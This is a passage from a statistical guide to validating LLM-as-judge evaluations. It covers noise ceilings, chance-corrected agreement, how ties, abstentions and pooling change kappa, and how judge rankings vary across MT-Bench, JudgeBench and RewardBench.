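Even if the square roots overestimate the ceilings, the judge's normalised score is still higher on preferences than on harm, although its accuracy on preferences is 18 points lower. A predictor could always imitate a random person by choosing each label as often as people do on that item, so no ceiling is below human-human agreement. The judge's normalised score is therefore at least 0.70 on preferences and at most 0.67 on harm. With real data, sampling error could easily exceed a worst-case margin this small.

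### Dividing by a small number

Wong and colleagues apply Spearman's correction to two groups of raters who label the same items. They divide cross-kappa, the agreement between the groups, by the agreement within them:

normalised cross-kappa = κx / √(IRR_X × IRR_Y)

IRR (inter-rater reliability) is measured here by the kappa among raters within one group. If the two groups' labels differ only by random noise, all three kappas are equal and the normalised score is 1, however noisy the labels are. If one group consists of repeated runs of a judge, the formula estimates how the judge would score without run-to-run variation, which is useful only if the team plans to average many runs.

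Their facial-expression data from three cities contain four million judgements. The videos, platform and form were the same in each city, so differences between the results come from the raters. The table shows three of the 31 emotion labels for Mexico City and Budapest.

| Emotion | Kappa within Mexico City | Kappa within Budapest | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
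| Awe | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

The cross-kappa for "awe" is only 0.08, but raters within each city hardly agreed on awe either. The normalised score is 0.69, which suggests that the two cities' average judgements are fairly similar. A low cross-kappa can stay low after normalisation, since raters can agree well within each city and not at all between cities, as happens with "contentment" (discussed in a later section).

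The normalised score for "awe" is much less certain than the one for "love", because its denominator is only 0.12. An error of 0.02 in cross-kappa would change the score for "awe" by 0.17, but the score for "love" by less than 0.04. If both within-city kappas for "awe" were wrong by 0.02 in the same direction, its normalised score could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.83. "Contemplation" has an even smaller denominator, so its score of 0.90 is also less certain than the nearly identical score for "love". Wong and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work and suggest estimating them by resampling.

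Noise in the denominator also raises normalised scores on average. Suppose the true reliability of both groups is 0.10 and their agreement with each other is 0.08, so the correct normalised score is 0.80. If a small sample is equally likely to estimate the reliabilities both as 0.05 or both as 0.15, the normalised score will be either 1.60 or 0.53, with an average of 1.07.

Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, used the same kind of ratio on brain recordings from people who looked at photographs of Berlin streets before rating them on scales such as safety and beauty. They tested whether the brain's response to a street depended on which rating came next. The true ratio can't exceed 1, but their estimate was 1.06 overall and 1.22 in the period when reliability was lowest, at 0.084. They attribute part of the excess to dividing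 by noisy estimates.

Wong and colleagues also note that Spearman's correction occasionally gives values above 1. An evaluator who gets such a value should check the sample size and whether the errors are independent before concluding that the judge has superhuman skill.

### Upper and lower noise ceilings

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they test models of the brain, because recordings differ between people and between repeats of the same image. They use the term "noise ceiling" for the score that the true model would achieve. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) explains how to estimate upper and lower bounds on this ceiling without knowing the true model.

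To estimate the ceiling's upper bound, researchers find the single prediction that best fits all participants' data, usually their average, and score it on those same participants. No model that makes one prediction for everyone can score higher on these data. But the prediction is also fitted to the participants' noise, so it scores higher than the true model would. To estimate the lower bound, researchers leave out one participant, average the others' data and score that average against the data of the person left out, repeating this for each participant. Averaging a limited number of people leaves some noise, so this score is expected to be lower than the true model's.

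The same method works for labels. In the 80% example, suppose five people label each pair. On average, a person matches the majority of all five labels, including their own, 81.4% of the time, and the majority of the other four, with ties broken at random, 73.8% of the time. The true ceiling of 80% lies between these two figures.

The upper bound can be badly misleading with a small panel. If all five people answered by tossing a coin, each would still match the majority 68.8% of the time, because the majority includes their own vote. The lower bound would be 50%, which is correct because there is nothing to predict.

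For correlations, Tan and Deng give the corresponding result that the upper bound approaches 1/√n when the data from n people are pure noise. This correlation arises because each person's own data make up one nth of the average. The value of 1/√n is 0.128 for their 61 participants and would be 0.45 for five. They checked the result on recordings from just before each photograph appeared, which contain no information about the photograph. The upper bound there averaged 0.128 and the lower bound 0.000.

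Tan and Deng therefore divide by the lower bound. Their best vision model correlated at 0.098 with individual participants' data, which is 51% of the lower bound of 0.193. As a check, they applied Spearman's correction to the model's correlation with the group average, which gave 0.456. Squaring this gives 0.21, so a model at "half of the noise ceiling" explains only about a fifth of the reliable variance. Readers need to know whether a paper's score is a proportion of the ceiling correlation or of the reliable variance.

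The bias affects the ceiling in *TASTE*, the study of design preferences, where the average designer agreed with the majority of a five-person panel 74.1% of the time. Since 46.6% of pairs split three to two, the average designer could have matched the majority of the other four on at most about 67% of pairs, counting ties as half. The 74.1% must therefore include each designer's own vote, and designers choosing at random would have scored 68.8% on the same measure.

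Yet 74.1% may also be too low as a ceiling for a predictor. If about 68.5% of designers favoured the popular answer on every pair, panels of five would produce almost exactly the reported figures, with 46.6% close splits and 73.8% average agreement. A predictor that always chose the popular answer would then match the panel's majority on 82% of pairs, so a score above 78%, which the study treats as a sign of error, could be genuine.

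In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) examine the common estimators mathematically and test them on simulated and real recordings. They mention earlier work on the common mistake of treating the correlation between two halves of the data as the highest correlation a model could reach. The correlation between halves limits the share of variance a model can explain, which is a squared correlation, so the highest reachable correlation is its square root. If the two halves correlate at 0.36, the ceiling is 0.60.

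Each estimator's accuracy depends on whether the repeated recordings contain the same signal. When one person sees the same images several times under identical conditions, comparing the variance of the average with the variance between repeats gives the right ceiling if the recordings are long enough. The split-half method that Parkinson and colleagues used on their street ratings also works if the number of repeats is even and their noise is equal. For models that predict single recordings, the leave-one-out estimate approaches the ceiling from below, and the estimate that includes each recording in its own average normally approaches it from above.

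When the recordings come from different people, whose brains respond differently, all these estimators can be too low. The error for averaged recordings shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings, but the error for single recordings never disappears. In the simulations, even the supposed upper bound fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more recordings. A more elaborate method predicts one person's recording from the others' and extrapolates to an unlimited number of people. Maier and colleagues show that this method also tends to underestimate the ceiling, which may explain why published models often exceed ceilings calculated with it.

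The lasting error for single recordings arises because brain models usually make a separate prediction for each person. Most AI judges give one verdict for everybody, so they don't have this error, but a reward model tailored to individual users would. If some of the 20% who reject the popular answer do so because of stable personal tastes, a tailored model could learn those tastes and match people more than 80% of the time.

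Maier and colleagues also warn that noise shared between recordings raises every estimate, because the estimators count it as signal. They recommend that researchers who have only a lower bound on the ceiling report an interval from the raw score to the raw score divided by that bound, with the upper end capped at 1. A judge with a kappa of 0.50 and a ceiling of at least 0.60 would have a normalised score between 0.50 and 0.83.

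### Ceilings from soft labels

If a dataset has many labels per item, the ceiling can come directly from the way people split. A soft label is the share of people who choose a given label for an item, such as 0.8 for "left". A predictor that always picks the popular answer is wrong about a random person as often as people choose the less popular one. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses this to estimate the lowest possible error rate on two-label tasks:

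lowest possible error = average over items of min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the soft label. For three items with soft labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. They average 0.33, so the ceiling on accuracy is 67%. Unlike the square root, this method doesn't need every item to be equally difficult.

The method needs enough labels per item, because small samples overstate how much people agree. With one label per item, nobody can disagree, so the estimated ceiling is 100%. In the 80% example, the estimate averages 84% with three labels per item and 81.4% with five. The 81.4% equals the upper noise ceiling above because the two calculations are identical.

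*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias is always in the same direction. With m labels per item, it shrinks in proportion to 1/m when people clearly favour one label, but can shrink as slowly as 1/√m when they are almost evenly divided. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the paper shows that about 50 labels per image keep the bias below 0.3 percentage points. Under the earlier guarantee, it could have been as large as 56 points.

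Even so, an image classifier beat the ceiling estimated from those labels. The people who provided the soft labels saw the photographs only after they had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which made some hard to recognise. The dataset's official labels began with web searches for each class, which returned the full-size photographs. The soft labels therefore came from a harder task than the one the classifier was tested on. The same could happen in a safety evaluation if the raters who supply the soft labels see only a response, while those who supply the test labels see the whole conversation.

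A cheaper option is to ask a language model how confident it is and use its answers as soft labels. Ushio and colleagues show that this can fail even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the model is right as often as its scores imply. On evenly split pairs, a model that always reported 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its soft labels would put the ceiling at 50%, however easy the pairs were. They also found that a standard recalibration method gives a sound estimate if the original scores rank the items correctly.

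Most datasets have only a few labels per item, so the choice of estimator can determine the conclusion. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a set of online comments labeled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. With seven possible emotions, a standard classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Inoshita estimated how much of that error was unavoidable using several methods, and the estimates ranged from 38% to 103%. Depending on the method, the classifier either had much room to improve or had already reached the ceiling.

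The estimators handle the shortage of labels differently. Treating the observed shares as the true ones overstates the ceiling, as in the example with three labels, and removing disagreements attributed to careless annotators raises it further. Other estimators allow for opinions that a sample of three people can miss, which lowers the ceiling. Three labels are too few to separate carelessness from real ambiguity, so the data don't determine which adjustment is right.

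Inoshita also uses separate annotators to estimate the ceiling and to score the classifier, so that the same accidental disagreements don't affect both. If a classifier still clearly beats its ceiling, Inoshita takes this as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked into the training data, or that the score and the ceiling use different kinds of label. The only conclusion that held under every variation of the method was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions was unavoidable.

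## How do ties, abstentions and averaging change the score?

Every agreement score starts from a table that counts how often the judge and the human gave each combination of labels. Before filling in that table, an evaluator must decide how to handle ties and missing verdicts, whether to pool datasets, how many grades to keep, and in what order the judge sees the answers. These decisions can change the score more than the choice between kappa, alpha and similar statistics.

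### Ties

Suppose a person compares 100 pairs of answers and calls 20 of them ties. Two judges then compare the same pairs, one that often declares a tie and one that never does.

| Human verdict | Cautious: A | Cautious: B | Cautious: tie | Decisive: A | Decisive: B | Decisive: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Tie | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

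An evaluator could score these verdicts in at least four ways. One is half credit, which makes kappa a weighted kappa that places a tie halfway between A and B.

| Rule | Cautious: accuracy | Cautious: kappa | Decisive: accuracy | Decisive: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair that either rater calls a tie | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Drop only the human's ties and count the judge's as misses | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
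| Treat a tie as a third label | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Give half credit when only one rater says "tie" | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The cautious judge's kappa ranges from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on how ties are handled. The choice of statistic matters much less when ties count as a third label, since kappa, pi, alpha, S and AC1 for this judge then all fall between 0.36 and 0.37. The tie rule also determines which judge looks better. Dropping all ties favours the cautious judge, partly because it is then scored on only 56 pairs, compared with 80 for the decisive judge.

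Each rule suits a different use. If a team will toss a coin whenever the judge declares a tie, half credit gives the accuracy it can expect on pairs with a clear human preference. If the team wants to know when two answers are equally good, ties should be a third label. Dropping ties shows only how reliable the judge is when it picks a winner.

The same kind of reversal occurs in real data. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. As a judge, GPT-4.1 picked the same winner as the voter 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times. A method that checks which key facts each answer contains agreed with the voter 1,862 times and picked the opposite winner 817 times. With ties dropped, the key-fact method is more accurate, at 69.5% against 67.6%. But GPT-4.1 declared ties on only 4.25% of the single-turn queries,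 so it made more correct choices overall. If a tie counts as half a point or zero on pairs where the voter chose a winner, GPT-4.1 scores higher.

Dropping ties also makes a dataset easier to judge. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that voters declared a tie in 11.4% of comparisons for the median pair of models in Chatbot Arena. For pairs whose win rates were within ten points of an even split, the median was 21.1%. Dropping ties therefore removes a larger share of the comparisons between closely matched models, where a judge is most likely to make mistakes.

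Some ties come from the scoring format. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores in 66.5% of comparisons. It agreed with the reference scores on 67.6% of comparisons where neither set of scores had a tie, and on 55.2% when its ties earned half credit. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better, instead of scoring each one, reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised accuracy with half credit from 60.5% to 80.6%. Excluding ties would have hidden most of this improvement, because accuracy without them rose only from 75.2% to 81.1%.

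An evaluator can also break ties by using the probabilities that a language model judge assigns to each possible score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking the most likely score produces more ties than taking the probability-weighted average. For one judge on a nine-point scale, the most likely scores tied on 13–17% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the average score identified the better answer 64–72% of the time.

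Machine translation researchers had already met the problem with automatic metrics. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give an example in which people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. A second scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which misses all six ties and gets nine pairs right. Three versions of Kendall's tau that the field's annual workshop had used give the first metric 0.78 and the second 1.0, because they ignore pairs that people tied. *Ties Matter* recommends counting a correctly predicted tie as correct, which gives 0.93 and 0.60. To avoid penalising metrics that rarely produce exact ties, it also introduces ties into a metric's scores before comparing it with others.

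Human labels need a tie rule too. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied 10,461 pairs of answers that two crowdworkers and two experts had each compared. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so their "majority label" often depended on the tie-breaking rule. When split votes counted as ties, experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs. When a split vote went to answer A if either rater had chosen it, and otherwise to B, the figure was 29.8%. It was 9.2% on pairs where no rule was needed because both groups were unanimous.

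*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in AI answers, reports how often each of its judges declares a tie, because differences in tie rates affect both raw and chance-corrected agreement. A reader with the full table of verdicts can also recalculate the score under any rule for handling ties.

### Instructions that produce ties

A judge's tie rate depends partly on its instructions. Zhao, Wang and Chen, whose study of displayed citations came up earlier, gave judges five versions of the instructions. Under the mildest, judges had to choose the better answer but could declare a tie. Under the strictest, they had to declare a tie whenever both answers reached the same correct conclusion, even if one explained it better.

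The stricter instructions removed the bias toward displayed citations, as intended. When two answers had the same content and only one displayed citations, the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time under the mildest instructions and never under strict ones.

The drawback appeared on 100 other pairs. In each pair, both answers were correct, but one included citations and left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Human annotators nearly always preferred the other, complete answer. The table shows how often each judge also preferred it. Nearly all of each judge's other verdicts were ties.

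| Judge | Pick the better answer | Ignore citation formatting | Put correctness first | Tie if both are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

The last column mostly shows judges following an instruction not to reward better reasoning. The "correctness first" column is stronger evidence, because those instructions allowed judges to break ties by how complete the evidence was. Claude still declared a tie on 28.5% of comparisons. If a pair counts as tied when either answer order produced a tie, Claude tied 42% of the pairs, and people called only about one in eight of those pairs a tie.

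Dropping ties would hide this loss. Claude never preferred the weaker answer under the last two sets of instructions, so its accuracy with ties dropped is 100% under both. If ties count as half correct, its accuracy is 86% under "correctness first" and 56% under the strictest instructions.

Zhao, Wang and Chen also tested a two-step method. The judge first converts both answers into records that omit the citations but keep the reasoning and note any missing support, then compares the records. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 96.5–100% of comparisons. The method costs more than five times as much as a single call, and its first step may do part of the judging by noting what is missing. Still, the results show that a judge can ignore citations and distinguish the answers.

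### Abstentions

A tie is a verdict about two answers, while an abstention means the rater could not reach a verdict. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a person and a judge decide whether each of 100 responses meets a criterion, and either may answer "cannot assess".

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Human: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
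| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

They compare three ways to handle the abstentions:

| Treatment of abstentions | Responses counted | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Recode them as "unmet" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep them as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Excluding abstentions measures how well the two raters agree when both decide. The result applies to all 100 responses only if abstaining is unrelated to whether the raters would have agreed, which is doubtful because raters tend to abstain on difficult cases. If both raters had to decide on the other 30 responses, their overall agreement could be from 50% to 80%. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting the share of responses covered. A kappa of 0.7 is weaker evidence of agreement across the full dataset when 40% of verdicts are abstentions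 than when 5% are.

Recoding abstentions as "unmet" measures whether the judge and the person credit the same responses. This is reasonable if a response that nobody can assess will fail anyway, but it hides the difference between doubt and a negative verdict. After recoding, the raters agree on 40 "unmet" responses, but on 20 of those at least one rater had abstained.

A third label also tests whether the judge abstains on the same responses as the person. The judge abstained on 10 of the 20 responses that the person could not assess. Unweighted kappa penalizes "met" against "cannot assess" as much as "met" against "unmet". Halving the penalty for disagreements that involve an abstention barely changes kappa in this example (it remains 0.37), but it could matter more in a table with more of these disagreements.

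Evaluations also need a rule for judge outputs that a program cannot read. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, reruns the judge when a verdict is unreadable and records a tie if the second attempt also fails. A tie counts as half a win for each model, so a repeated formatting failure has the same effect on the score as a verdict that the two answers are equally good.

### Averaging and pooling

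Many evaluations check several criteria or combine several datasets, then report one number. Rao and Callison-Burch describe two criteria, one that 80% of responses meet and one that only 5% meet. The judge's kappa with a person is 0.9 on the common criterion and 0.2 on the rare one. The mean of the two is 0.55, but they estimate that pooling all the decisions in one table gives a kappa of about 0.85. If the judge and the person mark responses as meeting each criterion at the same rate as each other, the pooled kappa is 0.89.

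The pooled kappa is high because responses usually meet one criterion and rarely meet the other, and the judge gets credit for reflecting that difference. Even if its kappa on the rarely met criterion were 0, the pooled kappa would be 0.87. If its kappa were 0 on both criteria, the pooled kappa would still be 0.58.

The same thing can happen when a team pools datasets. Suppose a judge and a person label 100 responses to attack prompts and 100 to ordinary prompts. Each labels 90% of the first set and 10% of the second as harmful, but within each set their labels match only as often as they would by chance.

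| | Both say harmful | Only human | Only judge | Neither | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Ordinary prompts | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Pooled | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Pooling leaves observed agreement at 82%, but expected agreement falls to 50% because the combined labels are evenly split. Kappa is then 0.64, which reflects only the difference between the two sets. The judge could get this score by recognising attack prompts without reading the responses, but it would then be useless for finding the harmful responses within either set.

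Landesberg separates these two sources of agreement by splitting the covariance between judge and reference labels into between-group and within-group parts. In the example, each rater's rate of "harmful" labels is 0.4 above the overall average in one set and 0.4 below it in the other, so the between-group covariance is 0.16. The within-group covariance is 0. Dividing 0.16 by the variance of the pooled labels, 0.25, gives 0.64.

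In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad. When GPT-5 had to choose the best of four answers to a prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have.

Averaging separate scores avoids this inflation, but correlation is undefined for a group whose labels are all the same, and evaluators often leave such groups out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this practice can raise a metric's score for being less precise. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bands, many difficult groups became all ties and were left out, and the average correlation rose sharply. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend listing such groups as "not available",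 with their label counts.

A third option is to combine the criteria into one verdict per response, for example by passing a response only if it meets every criterion, and calculate agreement on those verdicts. This suits a team that will accept or reject whole responses.

### Weights and the number of grades

Weighted kappa usually suits ratings from 1 to 5, and its value depends on the weights. Linear weights make a four-grade disagreement four times as serious as a one-grade disagreement, while quadratic weights make it 16 times as serious.

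Suppose a person grades 100 responses from 1 to 5 and gives each grade to 20 of them. The near-miss judge matches the person on 60 responses and is one grade off on the other 40. For each pair of neighbouring grades, it mistakes the lower for the higher as often as the higher for the lower. The reversing judge matches the person on 80 responses, but gives a 5 to ten that the person graded 1 and a 1 to ten that the person graded 5.

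| | Near-miss judge | Reversing judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 80% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Kappa after merging grades 1–3 and 4–5 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

A paper that reports only "weighted kappa" doesn't specify the weights, which could change which judge looks better. Quadratic weights suit a team that can tolerate small errors but not large ones, while unweighted kappa suits a team that needs the exact grade.

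Merging grades raises observed agreement because disagreements within each merged group disappear, but it also raises expected agreement because there are fewer labels. For the near-miss judge, 30 of the 40 disagreements disappear and kappa rises from 0.50 to 0.79. For the reversing judge, all 20 disagreements remain while expected agreement rises from 20% to 52%, so kappa falls from 0.75 to 0.58. Kappa also depends on the cut-off, and if only a 5 counts as a pass, the near-miss judge's kappa is 0.69.

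In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning when told not to, two judges assigned one of five labels to each of 572,645 outputs and agreed on 96.92%. Merging the four labels other than explicit reasoning raised agreement to 97.30%. Nearly nine in ten of the original disagreements were therefore about whether an output contained explicit reasoning, the distinction that mattered most to the study. The rise in raw agreement doesn't show whether kappa rose or fell.

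Even the output format can change a judge's verdict. Jha asked one judge to compare the same 500 pairs twice on a five-point scale, giving its verdict first in a structured data format and then as a bare number. The two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of the pairs.

### Answer order

The order of the answers can make kappa meaningless. Suppose a dataset always puts the human-preferred answer first, so the human label is always "first". If the judge picks the first answer on 95% of pairs, observed agreement is 95%. Expected agreement is also 95%, because when the human label never varies, it equals the rate at which the judge picks the first answer. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0. It is also 0 for any other judge, except one that always picks the first answer, for which kappa is undefined (0/0). Norman and colleagues identified this problem in the standard set-up for testing judges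 on RewardBench and fixed it by randomising the order of each pair.

A fixed order also distorts accuracy. If a judge picks the first answer on a fifth of pairs without comparing the two, and judges the rest correctly, it is 100% accurate when the preferred answer always comes first. When the order is randomised, its accuracy is 90% and its kappa is 0.80.

Randomising the order balances this bias across the dataset, but individual verdicts can still depend on which answer came first. To detect this, an evaluator can show the judge each pair in both orders. Jha did this with three judges, which reversed their preference on 24–45% of pairs. The evaluator must then decide whether to drop the reversed pairs, count them as ties or average the two verdicts, which is again a choice between tie rules. Jha's main comparison dropped them, which left 1,383 of 2,500 pairs for the least consistent judge.

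## What happens when the same judges are scored on several datasets?

Most studies validate a judge on one dataset, so nobody can tell how much of the judge's score depends on the dataset. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on three benchmarks with the same prompt template and settings. Nine providers released the judges between April 2024 and March 2026.

| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
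|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,391 | 350 | 2,981 |
| Lowest kappa | 0.376 | 0.271 | 0.616 |
| Highest kappa | 0.511 | 0.875 | 0.898 |
| Rank of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank of Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rank of DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Rank of Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| Rank of Minimax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

A kappa of 0.511 was the best result on MT-Bench, but it would have ranked 14th on JudgeBench and last on RewardBench. The benchmarks also differ in how well they separate judges. Across two years of OpenAI models, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 (GPT-4o) to 0.487 (GPT-4.1) and 0.606 (GPT-5.4), but on MT-Bench it barely changed (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457).

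Llama 3.3 70B had the largest change in rank, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench rank is more reliable. With 350 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its kappa is about ±0.10, and even at the top of that interval Llama would rank only 16th. On MT-Bench the interval is about ±0.03, but the judges' kappas are so close that a kappa 0.03 lower would have put Llama around 14th.

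The published ranks also show that the instability comes mainly from MT-Bench. JudgeBench and RewardBench rank the judges similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but MT-Bench's correlation with each of them is only about 0.50. One reason is that MT-Bench's labels reflect people's preferences. Another is how it handles ties, which also affects the study's main finding.

### How much of the gap comes from chance?

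Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance matches, but their own figures show that chance accounts for less than half of it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues put expected agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, but that would give a kappa of 0.77. Even an expected agreement of one half would give 0.70. A kappa of 0.511 would require an expected agreement of 69%. With two labels, that would mean both raters favored the same side, each choosing it about 81% of the time.

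The same check works for all three benchmarks. If two raters each use two labels equally often, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the judge's error rate. The table compares that prediction with the reported gaps, averaged over the 21 judges.

| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 83.1% | 79.1% | 91.2% |
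| Reported gap, in points | 38.6 | 23.7 | 10.2 |
| Gap predicted from chance alone | 16.9 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Unexplained | 21.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Chance explains nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is labeled as better. Chance explains less than half of the gap on MT-Bench, where people could also declare a tie.

The likely explanation for the rest is that the two scores cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues define raw agreement as excluding comparisons that the human called a tie, but they appear to calculate kappa on all three labels. Suppose people declare a tie on a share t of comparisons, and a judge never does. If the judge is right on a share a of the others, it matches people on a(1 − t) of all comparisons. Expected agreement is (1 − t)/2 if both answers win equally often, which gives

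kappa = (2a − 1) × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

The first factor is the kappa without ties, and the rest lowers it because the judge never declares a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 had a raw agreement of 0.843. If people called 22% of comparisons ties and Claude never did, its kappa would be 0.44 and its alpha 0.42, close to the reported 0.440 and 0.423.

The small difference between those two coefficients suggests that Claude and the people used some label at different rates. Claude showed almost no preference for either answer position, so that label was probably "tie". On JudgeBench and RewardBench, its kappa and alpha were identical to three decimal places.

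A tie rate of 22% is plausible for MT-Bench. When Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of human votes, about a third of the pairs included at least one tie, so between 17% and 34% of the votes must have been ties. They also found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of first-turn comparisons with ties included and 85% without them. Correcting the first figure for chance agreement of one third gives 0.49, and correcting the second for chance agreement of one half gives 0.70.

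The way ties are counted has a similar effect on agreement between judges. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of personalized emotional support, had three judge models compare responses in pairs. Any two judges agreed on 66–76% of comparisons when a tie counted as a label, and on 82–91% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie.

Balanced labels lower the agreement expected by chance, as the earlier comparison of preference pairs and harm labels showed. Norman and colleagues also explain the size of the MT-Bench gap by mistakenly saying that balanced labels raise chance agreement. The gap is smaller on RewardBench than on JudgeBench because the judges made fewer errors there.

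Their advice to report a chance-corrected score beside raw agreement is still sound, but the two scores should cover the same comparisons. Otherwise a reader may conclude that chance accounts for 39 points of a judge's agreement instead of about 17.

Ties also affect the ranking of judges. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same raw agreement on MT-Bench (0.845 and 0.843), but DeepSeek ranked third by kappa and Claude 13th. Ranking the judges by raw agreement instead of kappa raises MT-Bench's rank correlation with JudgeBench from 0.50 to 0.66, and with RewardBench from 0.51 to 0.69. Some of the instability in the rankings therefore reflects how closely each judge's use of ties matches people's, which JudgeBench and RewardBench don't test.

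Noise in the human labels partly explains why the MT-Bench scores are so close together. With ties included, two people agree on 63–67% of comparisons, a kappa of roughly 0.45 to 0.50. The judges' kappas look mediocre on Landis and Koch's scale, but they are close to the kappa between two people. If the ceiling lies between human-human kappa and its square root, dividing by it would widen the spread among judges from 13.5 points to between 20 and 28. That is still less than half of the 60-point spread on JudgeBench. The remaining difference probably comes from the questions, since many judges cannot tell which of two answers to a hard problem is correct.

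### Repeatable judges that favour one position

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges several times on the same comparisons and measured repeatability with alpha across runs. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins that went to the answer shown first.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 with itself. It also had the largest position bias of all 21 judges, at 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289, the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Kimi K2.5 was less repeatable than either on JudgeBench, with an alpha of 0.901, but its kappa there was 0.720.

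A judge can repeat its mistakes, so this combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, is not contradictory. Their set-up also makes high repeatability easier to achieve, because they ran every judge at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output at each step.

Position effects help explain why some judges did worse on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench comparisons when the answers swapped places, but on 25.3% of JudgeBench comparisons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.8% and 2.2%. Judges may rely more on position when they can't identify the correct answer.

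Repeatability is much lower when a model samples its outputs at random, as chatbots normally do. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. On MT-Bench, alpha between runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons.

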